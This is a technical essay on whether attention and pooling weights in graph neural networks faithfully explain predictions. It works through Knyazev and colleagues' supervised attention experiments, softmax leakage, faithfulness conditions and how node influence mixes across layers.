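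Most attention models learn their weights only from the task's answers, which Knyazev and colleagues call unsupervised attention. For supervised attention, they added a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + (β/N) Σ_i α_i^GT log(α_i^GT / α_i)

Here α_i^GT is the correct weight for node i, α_i is the network's weight, N is the number of nodes and β sets the strength of the term. If the correct weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the network gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum is about 0.22. The sum is zero only when the weights match. Weakly supervised attention uses the same loss, but another trained network supplies the target weights.

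The table gives their results in percent for ChebyGIN, a GNN of their own design and the strongest of the three they tried. A single ChebyGIN layer combines averages of the features at several distances from each node. The models with attention also delete every node whose weight is below a threshold. Each number is an average over 100 training runs for Colors and 10 for the other tasks, with the standard deviation given where it is above 5 points.

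| Test set | No attention | Unsupervised | Weakly supervised | Supervised | Correct weights given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, original | 100 | 80 ± 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Colors, larger | 93 ± 12 | 16 ± 10 | 90 ± 6 | 94 ± 8 | 100 |
| Colors, larger with new colours | 15 ± 7 | 11 ± 6 | 73 ± 14 | 75 ± 17 | 100 |
| *Colors, attention AUC* | – | 67 ± 31 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Triangles, original | 66 | 67 | 68 | 88 | 99.8 |
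| Triangles, larger | 30 | 26 | 30 | 48 | 99.4 |
| *Triangles, attention AUC* | – | 77 | 88 | 96 | 100 |
| Digits, original | 97.4 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Digits, noisy | 80 ± 12 | 80 ± 23 | 88.8 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| Digits, noisy with colour | 79 ± 11 | 77 ± 22 | 86 ± 9 | 86 ± 16 | 95.1 |
| *Digits, attention AUC* | – | 78 ± 31 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |

Unsupervised attention, the kind people usually want to read as an explanation, almost never performed better than no attention, and on the larger Colors graphs it reduced accuracy from 93% to 16%. Its weights were also poor indicators of which nodes were important, even in Colors, where attention acted on the raw features and a node's colour determines whether it is important.

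Supervised attention helped most with the new colours, where accuracy rose from 15% to 75%. The fourth channel was zero throughout training, so a network couldn't learn what to do with it. Without attention, every node in a new colour disturbs the count. Attention that deletes all but the green nodes removes the disturbance before it reaches the later layers.

For the networks without attention, Knyazev and colleagues ranked the nodes using their test that removes one node at a time. On Colors, this ranking identified the green nodes with an AUC of 99.8%, far better than the 67% for unsupervised attention in networks trained to use it. On Triangles, the two methods were about equal (79% and 77%). On the digits, attention had a slightly higher average AUC (78%, against 72%), but its AUC varied greatly between runs.

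On the digits, using top-k pooling instead of a threshold gave an average AUC of 52% with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the weights favoured the strokes of the digit in some runs and the background in others. These models still classified 92.9% of the clean images correctly. A digit's background outlines it about as well as its strokes do, so weights on the background may accurately show what some of these networks used. Those networks would then be similar to the one that counts red nodes to find the number of green ones.

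### Why nearly correct attention is not good enough

Across the 100 runs on Colors, accuracy rose exponentially with attention AUC and approached 100% only when the AUC did too. At an AUC of 99%, accuracy was already much lower. The results on Triangles loosely fit this pattern. Raising the AUC from 77% to 88% barely changed accuracy, while raising it from 96% to 100% on the larger graphs increased accuracy from 48% to 99.4%. Knyazev and colleagues regard this as only partial confirmation because none of their trained models reached a high enough AUC on Triangles to show the jump in accuracy.

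Part of the reason is that the AUC averages over pairs of nodes, while the task requires an exact count. A graph of 200 nodes, 10 of them green, has 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs of a green and a non-green node. If two non-green nodes have larger weights than all the green ones, 20 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is still 98.9%. But any threshold that keeps all the green nodes also keeps those two, which gives an answer of 12 instead of 10.

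In Colors, a mistake also affects every node of a colour, because the score is a projection of the raw features and nodes of the same colour get the same score. Suppose training ends with p = (2, 3, 2, 0) for red, green, blue and the fourth channel. Red and blue nodes score 2 and green nodes score 3, so the ranking is perfect on the training colours. But a node that mixes red and blue scores 4, above every green node. A perfect AUC on graphs with the training colours therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking on graphs with new colours.

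Even with good attention weights, a network can make wrong predictions if the pooling step keeps too many nodes. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which is simpler than ChebyGIN, reached an attention AUC of 99.9% on Colors with supervised attention and top-k pooling, but it got only 39% of the larger graphs right. It got 96% right when pooling used a threshold on the attention weights instead. The graphs never have more than 10 green nodes, and top-k pooling keeps a fixed share of all nodes. A share of 40% is enough to keep every green node in a graph of 25 nodes, but it keeps 80 nodes in a graph of 200.

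The near-perfect scores in the last column of the table may not come only from attending to the right nodes, because the correct weights also contain the answer. If each green node has a weight of 1/4, there are four green nodes. Similarly, a node that belongs to exactly one triangle has a weight of 1/(3 × the number of triangles). A network that receives these weights could in principle calculate the count from them.

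### Why the starting point decides the outcome

Unsupervised attention on Colors succeeded in some runs, depending mostly on the random starting value of p. The best direction for p is (0, 1, 0), which scores green nodes above all others, and Knyazev and colleagues measured how closely each starting value pointed that way. Runs that started far from it kept attending to the wrong nodes, even with longer training. The rest of the network, however, could recover from a bad start once attention was right.

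They describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The network has to understand the graph to find the important nodes, but it has to attend to the important nodes to learn to understand the graph. Their argument uses the gradient. If the node features are X = f(w), where w stands for the parameters that produce them, and attention gives Z = αX, then

∂Z/∂w = α ∂f/∂w

Suppose a graph has one green node with a starting attention weight of 0.02 and two red nodes with 0.49 each. A change in w that improves the green node's features counts about 1/25 as much as the same improvement for a red node. Training therefore makes the red nodes' features more useful, which makes the network more likely to keep its attention on them.

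The formula as written doesn't cover Colors, the task with the clearest evidence for it, because attention there multiplies the raw features, which have no parameters to train. But if the next layer multiplies Z by a matrix V, each node's part of the gradient for V is proportional to α_i X_i, so a node with a small weight hardly affects V either.

The attention scores have the same difficulty. When a softmax turns scores into weights α_i and the output is the weighted average z of some values v_i, the derivative of z with respect to the score of node i is α_i(v_i − z). Training is therefore slow to correct a weight that is too small. If pooling deletes the node, its features cannot affect the output.

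Supervising the attention weights breaks this cycle. The derivative of the extra loss term with respect to a node's score is proportional to α_i − α_i^GT, so it is largest in magnitude where attention is most wrong. For the neglected green node, this difference is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. In the experiments on Colors, supervised models reached perfect accuracy even from bad starting points, though more slowly.

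More features make a lucky start less likely. Knyazev and colleagues counted a start as good if the cosine of the angle between p and the best direction was above 0.5. A random direction has a 25% chance of meeting this threshold with three features, about 2% with 16 and below 0.2% with 32. When they gave ChebyGIN 32 input features on Colors, unsupervised attention had an average AUC of 69%, and the model gave the correct answer for only 1% of the larger graphs with new colours. Most real node features have far more than 32 dimensions, though a real task may also have more than one good direction.

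Replacing the vector p with a more flexible attention model, a small two-layer network, raised the unsupervised AUC from 67% to 91% on Colors and from 78% to 92% on the digits. On the digits, the standard deviation also fell from 31 points to 1. Attention stayed at the same layer in both cases, so how the network computes the scores can matter a great deal by itself.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, complained that it raised the problem of unrecoverable starting points without trying to solve it, and said that the choice of random distribution might matter. The published version tests several distributions. Larger starting values made unsupervised attention more likely to succeed, but success was still unlikely, and Knyazev and colleagues leave initialisation as an open problem.

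### Training labels from removing one node at a time

Supervised attention is rarely an option for real graphs, but the removal test offers a substitute, since it ranked nodes well in networks without attention. Knyazev and colleagues turned it into a way of producing labels:

1. Train a network without attention on the task.
2. Use that network to compute the removal score of every node in the training graphs.
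3. Train a new network with attention, using those scores in place of α^GT in the loss.

If the network in step 1 counts perfectly, the labels for Colors and Triangles equal the correct weights. Deleting one of four green nodes changes the count by 1, so each gets 1/4. In the graph with two triangles, deleting the shared node changes the count by 2 and deleting any other node changes it by 1, so the weights are again 1/3 and 1/6.

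On Colors, the network without attention counted almost perfectly, at least on graphs like those it was trained on, and weak supervision performed nearly as well as full supervision. On Triangles, the same network was right only 66% of the time. Weak supervision raised the attention AUC from 77% to 88% but hardly changed accuracy.

On the digits, weak supervision reached an AUC of 96.5%, although the removal scores themselves reached only 72%. The higher figure depends partly on prior knowledge, as Knyazev and colleagues found it useful to set the labels to zero for all patches with a brightness below 0.5. Brightness defines the correct answer in this task, so that step alone supplies much of the answer.

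They also tried the method on one dataset of scientific collaborations and two of proteins, training on small graphs and testing on a wider range of sizes. On D&D, one of the protein datasets, the training graphs had at most 200 nodes and the test graphs had 201 to 5,748. Accuracy was 29.7% without attention, 51.9% with unsupervised attention and 54.3% with weakly supervised attention, so unsupervised attention can help a lot on real data. Weak supervision added a further 0.6 to 2.4 points across the datasets, but the first NeurIPS reviewer also objected that results varied too much between runs for gains of this size to be significant. None of these datasets has known correct weights, so the experiments can't test whether the attention was right.

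*Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method, which trains attention on the effect of the weights as a whole. The method runs a layer twice, once with its learned edge weights and once with substitutes, such as random weights or weights that make each node attend only to itself. It subtracts the second set of class scores from the first and trains the difference to favour the correct class. For example, if the learned weights give scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for two classes and the substitutes give 1.5 and 1.2, the differences are 0.5 and −0.2, which favour the first class. This needs no label for any single node or edge. But the difference can also grow because the prediction with substitute weights gets worse, and the loss does not specify which neighbours should receive the weight. Wang and colleagues can apply the loss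 at every attention layer, but found that one or two layers were enough.

### What the study says about the choice of layer

Knyazev and colleagues claim, in one paragraph of their appendix, that attention in a deeper layer receives a much stronger signal than attention near the input, and that this improves performance. Attention near the input requires less computation because pooling shrinks the graph early. They also prefer attention near the input when the input features alone determine the right weights, as in Colors, or when the goal is to interpret the predictions. Deep features contain information about a large neighbourhood, so a weight on one node reflects the importance of that whole neighbourhood.

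Another NeurIPS reviewer asked which results supported this paragraph, but the published version still doesn't cite any. According to a note to the table of settings, applying attention at a hidden layer "improves results" on the digits compared with applying it to the input, but the note includes no figures for attention on the input.

The main results can't isolate the effect of the layer, because attention was applied at the same layer within each task. The layer differed between Colors and the digits, but so did the number of training graphs (500 and 60,000), the readout (a sum and a maximum) and the task. Unsupervised ChebyGIN had an AUC of 67% with input attention on Colors and 78% with deeper attention on the digits. The results varied widely between runs, but even if they hadn't, this difference would be weak evidence about the effect of depth.

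For Triangles, scores computed from the raw features cannot work, because a node's only feature is its number of edges, and every node has two edges in both a triangle and a square. The scoring step therefore has to use information from other nodes. A network could still compute the weights with a GNN and apply them to the raw features, but the study doesn't include this variant.

The digits would have been the best place for comparing attention at different layers, because brightness alone identifies the correct patches. Deeper attention would plausibly do better on the noisy images, because noise can make a single black patch look bright and averaging over nearby patches cancels some of that noise. The same averaging makes a deep weight harder to attribute to one patch. If averaging is the whole explanation, it would be hard to get the stronger signal without losing interpretability. This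 explanation, like the paragraph in the appendix, is based on reasoning rather than measurement. A measured comparison would need the same network on the same images, with attention applied at each layer in turn.

### Later experiments with known answers

*Understanding Pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (Grattarola, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) compares eight pooling methods, reusing Colors and Triangles, and its results agree with the poor performance of unsupervised attention. A GNN without pooling got 40.8% right on Colors and 93.5% on Triangles. Top-k pooling got 26.9% and 75.2%, and SAGPool got 34.4% and 80.3%. MinCut, which merges nodes into clusters instead of deleting them, did better than no pooling on both tasks, with 60.1% and 95.3%. The paper measures only accuracy, so its results don't show whether top-k pooling and SAGPool did worse because they chose the wrong nodes or for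 some other reason.

In Grattarola and colleagues' experiments on rebuilding sets of points from a pooled graph, Top-k pooling and SAGPool tended to cut off entire regions of the graph. Knyazev and colleagues had noticed the same tendency, since nearby nodes usually got similar weights, but they saw it as an advantage because it leaves fewer isolated nodes. Grattarola and colleagues see it as a reason to avoid these methods in general. It is also a reason to doubt that each node's weight measures the importance of that node alone. A later survey, *Graph Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), still described the interpretability of pooling as largely unexplored.

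For edge attention, the closest counterpart is the work of Neumeier and colleagues on small traffic graphs. They used a single GATv2 layer on raw features, so no deeper layers complicate the interpretation of its weights. Each graph has a central node and two outer nodes, with one number x per node. The network must find the node j with the largest sin(x_j − x_0), where x_0 belongs to the central node, and output the difference x_j − x_0. The correct attention weight is 1 for that node and 0 for the others. With several layers, the weights first have to be combined, a problem that *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) studies with known answers.

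In an easy version, all the numbers lie between 0 and π/2, and the outer node with the larger number is always the right one. GATv2 gave it the largest weight in every test graph. In a harder version, the numbers go up to π and the right node depends on the central node's number. With outer nodes at 1.5 and 2.5, the right one is 1.5 if the centre is at 0, but 2.5 if the centre is at 1. GATv2 gave the right node the largest weight in only 49.7% of cases, no better than choosing between the two outer nodes at random. The cause was the vanishing gradient for the receiving node's parameters. Giving the central node its own matrix in the update and replacing LeakyReLU with a smooth function raised the figure to 98.2%. Training from 100 random starting points confirmed that the original design's results depend heavily on the starting point. Applying attention to raw features therefore makes it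 clear which node a weight refers to, but doesn't ensure that the trained model gives the right node the largest weight.

In the easy version, GATv2 always gave the right node the largest weight, but that weight was usually fairly low, when the correct value was 1. The modified models gave the node at least 0.9 in more than 80% of the test graphs, but still sometimes gave it a low weight. Neumeier and colleagues conclude that the largest weight can identify the most relevant node, but that the size of a weight doesn't measure how relevant a node is.

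## Attention applied to the input features

When a network computes its attention scores from the raw features and applies the weights to those same features, each node's weight multiplies only that node's own input. Knyazev and colleagues make a stronger claim about pooling that also deletes the low-weight nodes at this layer. They say it makes predictions interpretable because the network uses only the nodes it kept. They don't prove this, and it is only partly true of the softmax weights they use.

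### What deleting nodes at the input guarantees

Let P be the set of nodes that pooling keeps, Z_i = α_i X_i the weighted features of each node i in P, and A_P the part of A that records edges between nodes in P. The claim is that the output depends only on A_P and the vectors Z_i.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Before any message passing, the network has only the vectors Z_i and A_P. If every kept node's vector depends only on the Z_i and A_P after one layer, the same is true after the next, because each kept node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours in A_P, which are also kept nodes. This therefore holds after the last layer, and since the readout combines only kept nodes, its output also depends only on the Z_i and A_P.

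In the line a–b–c, the nodes have features 1, 2 and 5. If c is deleted and a and b have weights of 1, then a and b each hold 3 after one layer of plain sums and 6 after two, and a sum readout gives 12. The result is still 12 if c's feature changes to 500 or a hundred new nodes are attached to c. The order matters because if the network passed messages once before deleting c, b would already hold 1 + 2 + 5 = 8.

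Many real designs break the proof somewhere. Azzolin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on faithfulness, list four conditions that stop the excluded part of a graph from leaking into the prediction of a self-explainable GNN:

- The classifier reads the raw features, not vectors that the selecting network has already mixed.
- Excluded parts get a score of exactly zero.
- The readout covers only the explanation.
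- Nodes collect messages only from their neighbours, with no shortcut such as an extra node joined to all the others.

The three self-explainable GNNs in Azzolin and colleagues' comparison (GISST, GSAT and RAGE) all lacked exact zeros and a restricted readout. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues had already questioned whether such models are as faithful as their design implies, in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023). Azzolin and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the classifiers in popular models seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

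The original top-k pooling network doesn't qualify either. Gao and Ji place a graph convolution before every pooling layer, and their skip connections carry the vectors of deleted nodes around the pooling step to later layers. They also connect nodes within two hops by replacing the adjacency matrix A with A², whose entry for two nodes counts the two-step paths between them. The pooled graph therefore retains information about deleted nodes. If pooling deletes b from the line a–b–c, a and c gain an edge that exists only because b was there. If three deleted nodes had each linked a to c, the entry would be 3.

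### Why small weights are not enough

*Hard* and *soft* each have two meanings in this literature. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a hard mask contains only zeros and ones, a soft mask contains values between 0 and 1, and applying a threshold to a soft mask makes it hard. In *GInX-Eval*, hard selection removes edges and nodes from the graph, while soft selection sets edge weights to zero but keeps every node. The guarantee holds only with hard selection as *GInX-Eval* defines it.

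Setting a node's input features to zero usually doesn't remove its effect on the output, because most layers add a bias. Suppose two green nodes have a feature of 1, a mask sets the features of all red nodes to 0, and the next layer adds 0.5 to every node's feature before a sum readout. With two red nodes the output is 2×1.5 + 2×0.5 = 4, and with six it is 6, so the output still depends on the number of red nodes.

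Small positive weights preserve more information about the input than zero weights do. A weight of 0.01 divides a feature by 100, but a later matrix can undo this by multiplying it by 100. If the next step is layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector to a standard size, the weight has almost no effect.

An example of soft attention on raw features comes from Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*. Their model, GISST, gives each edge a weight

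P_ij = sigmoid(bᵀ[x_i ⊙ p ‖ x_j ⊙ p])

where x_i and x_j are the raw features of the two end nodes, b is a learned vector, p holds a learned importance for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The GNN then runs on the weighted edges and weighted features. This gives one weight per edge for the whole network, whereas a GAT has a separate set in every layer and, as Lin and colleagues point out, no obvious way to combine them. Two penalties in the loss push the weights towards 0 or 1. One is the sum of the weights. The other is their entropy, which is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.06 for a weight of 0.99. But the sigmoid never reaches zero, so GISST removes nothing, and its weights carry no guarantee.

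Soft masks can also get misleadingly high scores in tests. The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) warns that a mask with the same value everywhere can score as highly faithful, since it amounts to giving the whole input as the explanation. The soft-mask methods in its comparison tended to produce nearly uniform masks.

### How softmax weights reveal the deleted nodes

Deleting nodes removes their features and edges, but the attention weights of the remaining nodes still depend on the deleted ones, because a softmax over the whole graph computes each weight from every node's score.

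Suppose the network should keep green nodes, and the score is 1 for green and 0 for red. A green node's weight is then e/(e·g + r) and a red node's is 1/(e·g + r), where g and r are the numbers of green and red nodes.

| Graph | Weight of each green node | Weight of each red node | Nodes above a threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 green, 2 red | 0.366 | 0.134 | The 2 green nodes |
| 2 green, 6 red | 0.238 | 0.087 | The 2 green nodes |

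Pooling keeps the same two green nodes, with the same features, in both graphs. But the later layers receive those features multiplied by the attention weight α, which is 0.366 in one graph and 0.238 in the other. From α, they can compute the number of red nodes as r = e/α − 2e, which gives 2 and 6. A network could use this to detect whether a graph has more than four red nodes, but its explanation would contain only the two green nodes.

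Which nodes pooling keeps can also depend on the nodes it deletes. A single red node has a weight of 0.155 and is kept, but when there are 13 red nodes, each green node's weight falls to 0.147 and pooling deletes the entire graph. Top-k pooling avoids this, but because k is a fixed share of the nodes, the number of kept nodes indicates the graph's approximate original size.

The leak shrinks as the scores move apart. If green nodes score 10 instead of 1, their weights are 0.49998 with two red nodes and 0.49993 with six, a difference probably too small to matter. Knyazev and colleagues chose softmax partly because it encourages sparse weights, so a well-trained model may separate the scores almost this widely, but a poorly trained model, whose explanations most need checking, may not.

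### Independent gates and binary masks

One fix is to apply the threshold to the raw scores, then take the softmax over only the kept nodes. With a score threshold of 0.5, both graphs in the table keep their green nodes, each with a weight of 1/2. Another fix is to give every node its own sigmoid gate. Green nodes then get sigmoid(1) = 0.73 and red nodes get sigmoid(0) = 0.5, regardless of what else the graph contains, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps only the green nodes. Gao and Ji use gates of this kind, but they still compare nodes with each other to choose the top k.

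With independent gates and a fixed threshold, the guarantee can omit the words "and their weights", because the output depends only on the nodes that pass the threshold. Deleting all the excluded nodes leaves the output unchanged, so Fidelity− is zero. Replacing them with nodes that pooling excluded from another graph also leaves the output unchanged, because a node that fails the threshold in one graph fails it in every graph. Altering an excluded node changes the output only if the node then passes the threshold, for example when a red node is turned green.

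A binary mask multiplies every kept node by 1, so the weights carry no information beyond the selection. Such a mask is hard to train because a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. *L2xGNN* (Serra and Niepert, 2022) addresses this problem for edges by estimating a gradient. The model adds random noise to the edge scores, picks the best subgraph with k edges, and runs a GNN on it. It then shifts the scores in the direction that would lower the loss, picks again, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two selections.

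For example, suppose two edges have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model can keep only one. Ignoring the noise, it keeps the first, so the mask is (1, 0). If the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask is (0.3, −0.2), using less of the first edge and more of the second would lower the loss. Subtracting this gradient from the scores gives (0.6, 1.0), which changes the mask to (0, 1). The original mask minus the new one, (1, −1), serves as the gradient with respect to the scores, so a training step lowers the first score and raises the second.

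Serra and Niepert found that the model was as accurate as GNNs that use the whole graph. However, it deletes only edges, and the GNN still receives every node's features. A node with no edges left can still reach the readout, so a network could count green nodes correctly even if its explanation contained no edge connected to a green node.

Cruder ways to impose exact zeros have mixed results. When Azzolin and colleagues gave GSAT hard scores, its accuracy fell from 92% to 53% on one synthetic dataset and from 90% to 54% on another. With the same change, RAGE's faithfulness score on a dataset of molecules rose from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 82% to 84%.

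Binary masks also fail to explain predictions faithfully if the selector can see the whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) describe graphs of red and blue nodes in which the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, both irrelevant to the task. The selector can compare the colours itself, then keep the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier then needs only the colour of the kept node to predict the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can be optimal for several self-explainable GNNs. It also arose in ordinary training, where a model called SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy on this task and produced explanations made up of green and violet nodes.

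If attention is applied to the input features and the gates are independent, each node's score depends only on its own raw features. The green node has the same features in every graph, so it always gets the same score, and pooling keeps it either in every graph or in none. A model that kept only green and violet nodes would give the same output for every graph, so an accurate model has to keep some red or blue nodes.

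A softmax brings the problem back, even with raw features. If each graph has one green node, one violet node and ten that are red or blue, and green and violet nodes score 2, blue nodes 1 and red nodes 0, a threshold of 0.15 always keeps only the green and violet nodes. The green node's weight is 0.221 with five blue nodes and 0.211 with six, and it keeps falling as blue nodes replace red ones. Checking whether this weight is below 0.216 therefore classifies every graph correctly, although the two nodes kept are irrelevant to the question.

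### Features that already describe the surroundings

The guarantee is about nodes, but people usually read it as a statement about what those nodes contain. That reading works when a feature is a colour or a chemical element, but not when the features are computed from the graph.

The most common case is the degree, the number of edges at a node. Some datasets have no node features, so researchers use the degree instead, as Knyazev and colleagues did for the scientific collaborations and Lin and colleagues did for discussions on Reddit. Suppose a hub has five neighbours and pooling keeps only the hub. The network then receives a single node without edges, but the node's feature is still 5, so the prediction can depend on all five deleted neighbours.

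A removal test can detect this only if it recomputes the hub's degree after deleting the neighbours. The feature then drops from 5 to 0, and the output may change. If the feature is left at 5, the output stays the same and the explanation looks perfect.

Positional encodings have the same effect over longer distances. They are extra features that describe a node's place in the graph. They are often taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from all the edges, so deleting one edge can change them at every node. In a model that uses them, even layer 0 contains information about the whole graph, so a weight on one node's input no longer refers to that node alone.

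### Identical features get identical weights

If nodes i and j have the same input features (X_i = X_j), any function of a node's raw features gives them the same score, and softmax, sigmoid gates and thresholds all preserve the tie. The network can learn which kinds of node matter, but it can't pick out one node for its position in the graph unless the features encode position.

In a graph made up of a separate triangle and square, with degree as the only node feature, all seven nodes have degree 2. Each therefore gets a softmax weight of 1/7, although the correct weight is 1/3 for each node in the triangle and 0 for each node in the square. The attention AUC stays at 50% however long the network trains. A threshold keeps all seven nodes or none. Top-k pooling with k = 3 has to break the tie, perhaps by the order in which the computer stores the nodes, in which case relabelling the same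 graph can change the explanation.

Molecules raise the same difficulty. If the features record only the element, a nitrogen atom in an NO₂ group gets the same weight as any other nitrogen atom. A network could still keep every nitrogen and oxygen atom and detect the NO₂ groups in later layers. Its prediction would then depend only on the highlighted atoms, but the highlighting wouldn't show which of them formed the group that decided the label.

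Weights on edges have this limit too when they are computed from the raw features of the two end nodes. Lin and colleagues tested GISST on large synthetic graphs containing small patterns such as five-node "houses", where the edges of a pattern are the correct explanation. GISST had higher precision than averaged GAT weights, gradients and GNNExplainer, by up to 0.241 on average. But 40 of the 50 features in these graphs had different averages for different classes of node, and a node's class shows whether it belongs to a pattern, so GISST could find many of the correct edges without using the graph's structure.

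Azzolin and colleagues later ran GISST on three synthetic datasets in which all nodes have the same features. It classified 92% to 100% of the graphs correctly. Its formula must give every edge in such a graph the same weight, so the GNN applied after the weighting distinguished the classes without help from the weights, and the weights couldn't explain its predictions.

### The nodes a model used and the right nodes

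Deleting nodes at the input can guarantee part of faithfulness, but it doesn't affect explanation accuracy. With independent gates, the network that counts green nodes by subtracting the number of red nodes from ten could keep only the red nodes. Deleting the green nodes would then leave the output unchanged, as the guarantee requires, but the explanation would mark the wrong nodes for the task. Training doesn't reliably prevent this, as the failed runs of unsupervised attention on Colors showed.

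The guarantee also shows only that the excluded nodes were unnecessary, not that the kept ones were needed. A network that keeps every node satisfies it trivially. This happened in Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where GSAT gave the entire graph as its explanation on a dataset of sentences. Their faithfulness test restores excluded parts of the graph and checks whether the prediction changes. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations on that dataset because nothing had been excluded.

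## Attention applied to deeper features

Step 3 of the argument for reading attention weights as explanations is that the vector a weight multiplies represents the corresponding node's own input. In deeper layers, that input can account for only a small part of the vector.

### How much of a node's vector is its own

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measure the mixture with derivatives. They define the influence of node y on node x after k layers as

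I(x, y) = Σ_a Σ_b |∂h_x,a^(k) / ∂h_y,b^(0)|

where h_y,b^(0) is input feature b of node y, and h_x,a^(k) is entry a of node x's vector at layer k. In words, change each of y's input features slightly, record how far each entry of x's vector moves, and add up the sizes. Dividing by the total over all nodes y gives shares that sum to one. At layer 0, a node's share of its own vector is 1.

Their main theorem concerns the graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines neighbours with fixed coefficients instead of learned attention. In the version they analyse, each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. According to the theorem, y's expected share of x's vector after k layers equals the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends at y. Each step of the walk picks the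 next node uniformly at random from the current node and its neighbours.

The proof applies the chain rule, which turns the derivative into a sum over all k-step paths between x and y. The term for each path is a product of the averaging coefficients along it, the learned matrices, and ReLU factors that are 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. The matrices are the same for every path. If the ReLU factors are also the same on average, only the averaging coefficients distinguish one node y from another. The product of these coefficients along a path is the probability that the walk takes that path.

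The assumption about the ReLUs is strong because it requires every path to be active with the same probability, whereas in a trained network the features determine which paths are active. The proof also averages the derivatives before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. In a network without ReLUs, neither problem arises and the result is exact. For trained GCNs, Xu and colleagues plotted influence next to the random walk's probabilities and found them close, but they give no numerical measure of the match.

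On a path of five nodes, the walk gives these shares of the middle node's vector:

| Layers | Node 1 | Node 2 | Middle node | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

After three layers, about three quarters of the middle node's vector comes from other nodes, and its own share is only slightly larger than each of its two neighbours' shares.

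The share of a node's vector that comes from its own input falls faster when the node has many neighbours. For a hub with nine neighbours, this share is only 0.1 after one layer. More layers don't always lower it further. If the nine neighbours have no other edges, half of each neighbour's vector after one layer comes from the hub's input, so the second layer raises the hub's share to 0.46.

The receptive field can also grow very quickly. In a large tree where every inner node has four neighbours, a node far from the edge of the tree has a receptive field of 1 + 4 = 5 nodes after one layer, 17 after two and 53 after three. After three layers, the node's own share is about 0.10. The 36 nodes three steps away contribute 0.29 in total, or 0.008 each, so most nodes in the receptive field have little individual influence.

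### What a weight on a mixed vector refers to

Suppose a GCN runs one layer on the five-node path, and node attention then puts a weight of 0.5 on node 2, 0.5 on node 4 and 0 on the rest. After that layer, one third of the vector at node 2 and one third of the vector at node 4 come from the middle node's input. The middle node therefore has the most influence on the weighted sum even though its attention weight is 0, since it contributes a third of the sum and each of the other four nodes contributes a sixth.

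Equal weights can also hide large differences in how much each node's input contributes. If the hub's nine neighbours have no other edges and all ten nodes get a weight of 0.1 after one layer, the hub's input supplies 46% of the weighted sum and each neighbour's supplies 6%, because the hub's features are in all ten vectors.

A weight at layer k can therefore show that the network used a vector centred on some node, and that the information in it came from within k hops of that node, but not which node in that neighbourhood mattered, or even whether the central one did. If the five nodes have input values of 0, 6, 0, 0 and 0, the middle node's vector after one layer is 2. A network that puts all its attention on that vector outputs 2, but the whole output comes from node 2's input of 6.

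The size of the neighbourhood also varies within a single graph. In a social network from Google+, Xu and colleagues compared a random walk that starts in the densely connected core with one that starts in a sparse, tree-like part. The walk from the core soon covered almost the whole graph. The other stayed among a few nodes until it reached the core after about five steps, then spread suddenly. Two nodes with the same attention weight at the same layer can therefore represent very different shares of the graph, from a handful of nodes to most of them.

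### Residual connections

The random walk describes plain averaging, but many GNNs add a residual connection, which carries a node's earlier vector past the averaging step. Xu and colleagues found that influence in a GCN with residual connections resembles a lazy random walk, which is more likely to stay at the current node. If each layer on the five-node path combines half of the old vector with half of the average, the middle node's share is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.41 after one, two and three layers. Without the connection, it is 0.33, 0.33 and 0.26.

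*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also describes residual connections as slowing the mixing, so that nodes keep their identity for longer. But they don't necessarily stop it. On the path, for example, the lazy walk and the ordinary walk have the same limit, in which the middle node's share is 0.23. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) makes the same point about residual connections in general.

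An initial residual connection has a more lasting effect because it adds the raw features again at every layer. If each layer on the path takes 80% of the average and 20% of the node's raw input, the middle node's share settles at 0.42 however many layers follow. In *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024) proved that, in networks without activation functions, part of the initial signal survives every layer with high probability. They warn that the residual connection doesn't help when all nodes start with the same features.

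Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees*, extended the analysis to networks with activation functions and let each node have its own residual strength. Their layer is

H^(ℓ+1) = σ(Λ𝒜H^(ℓ)W^(ℓ) + (I − Λ)H^(0)Θ^(ℓ))

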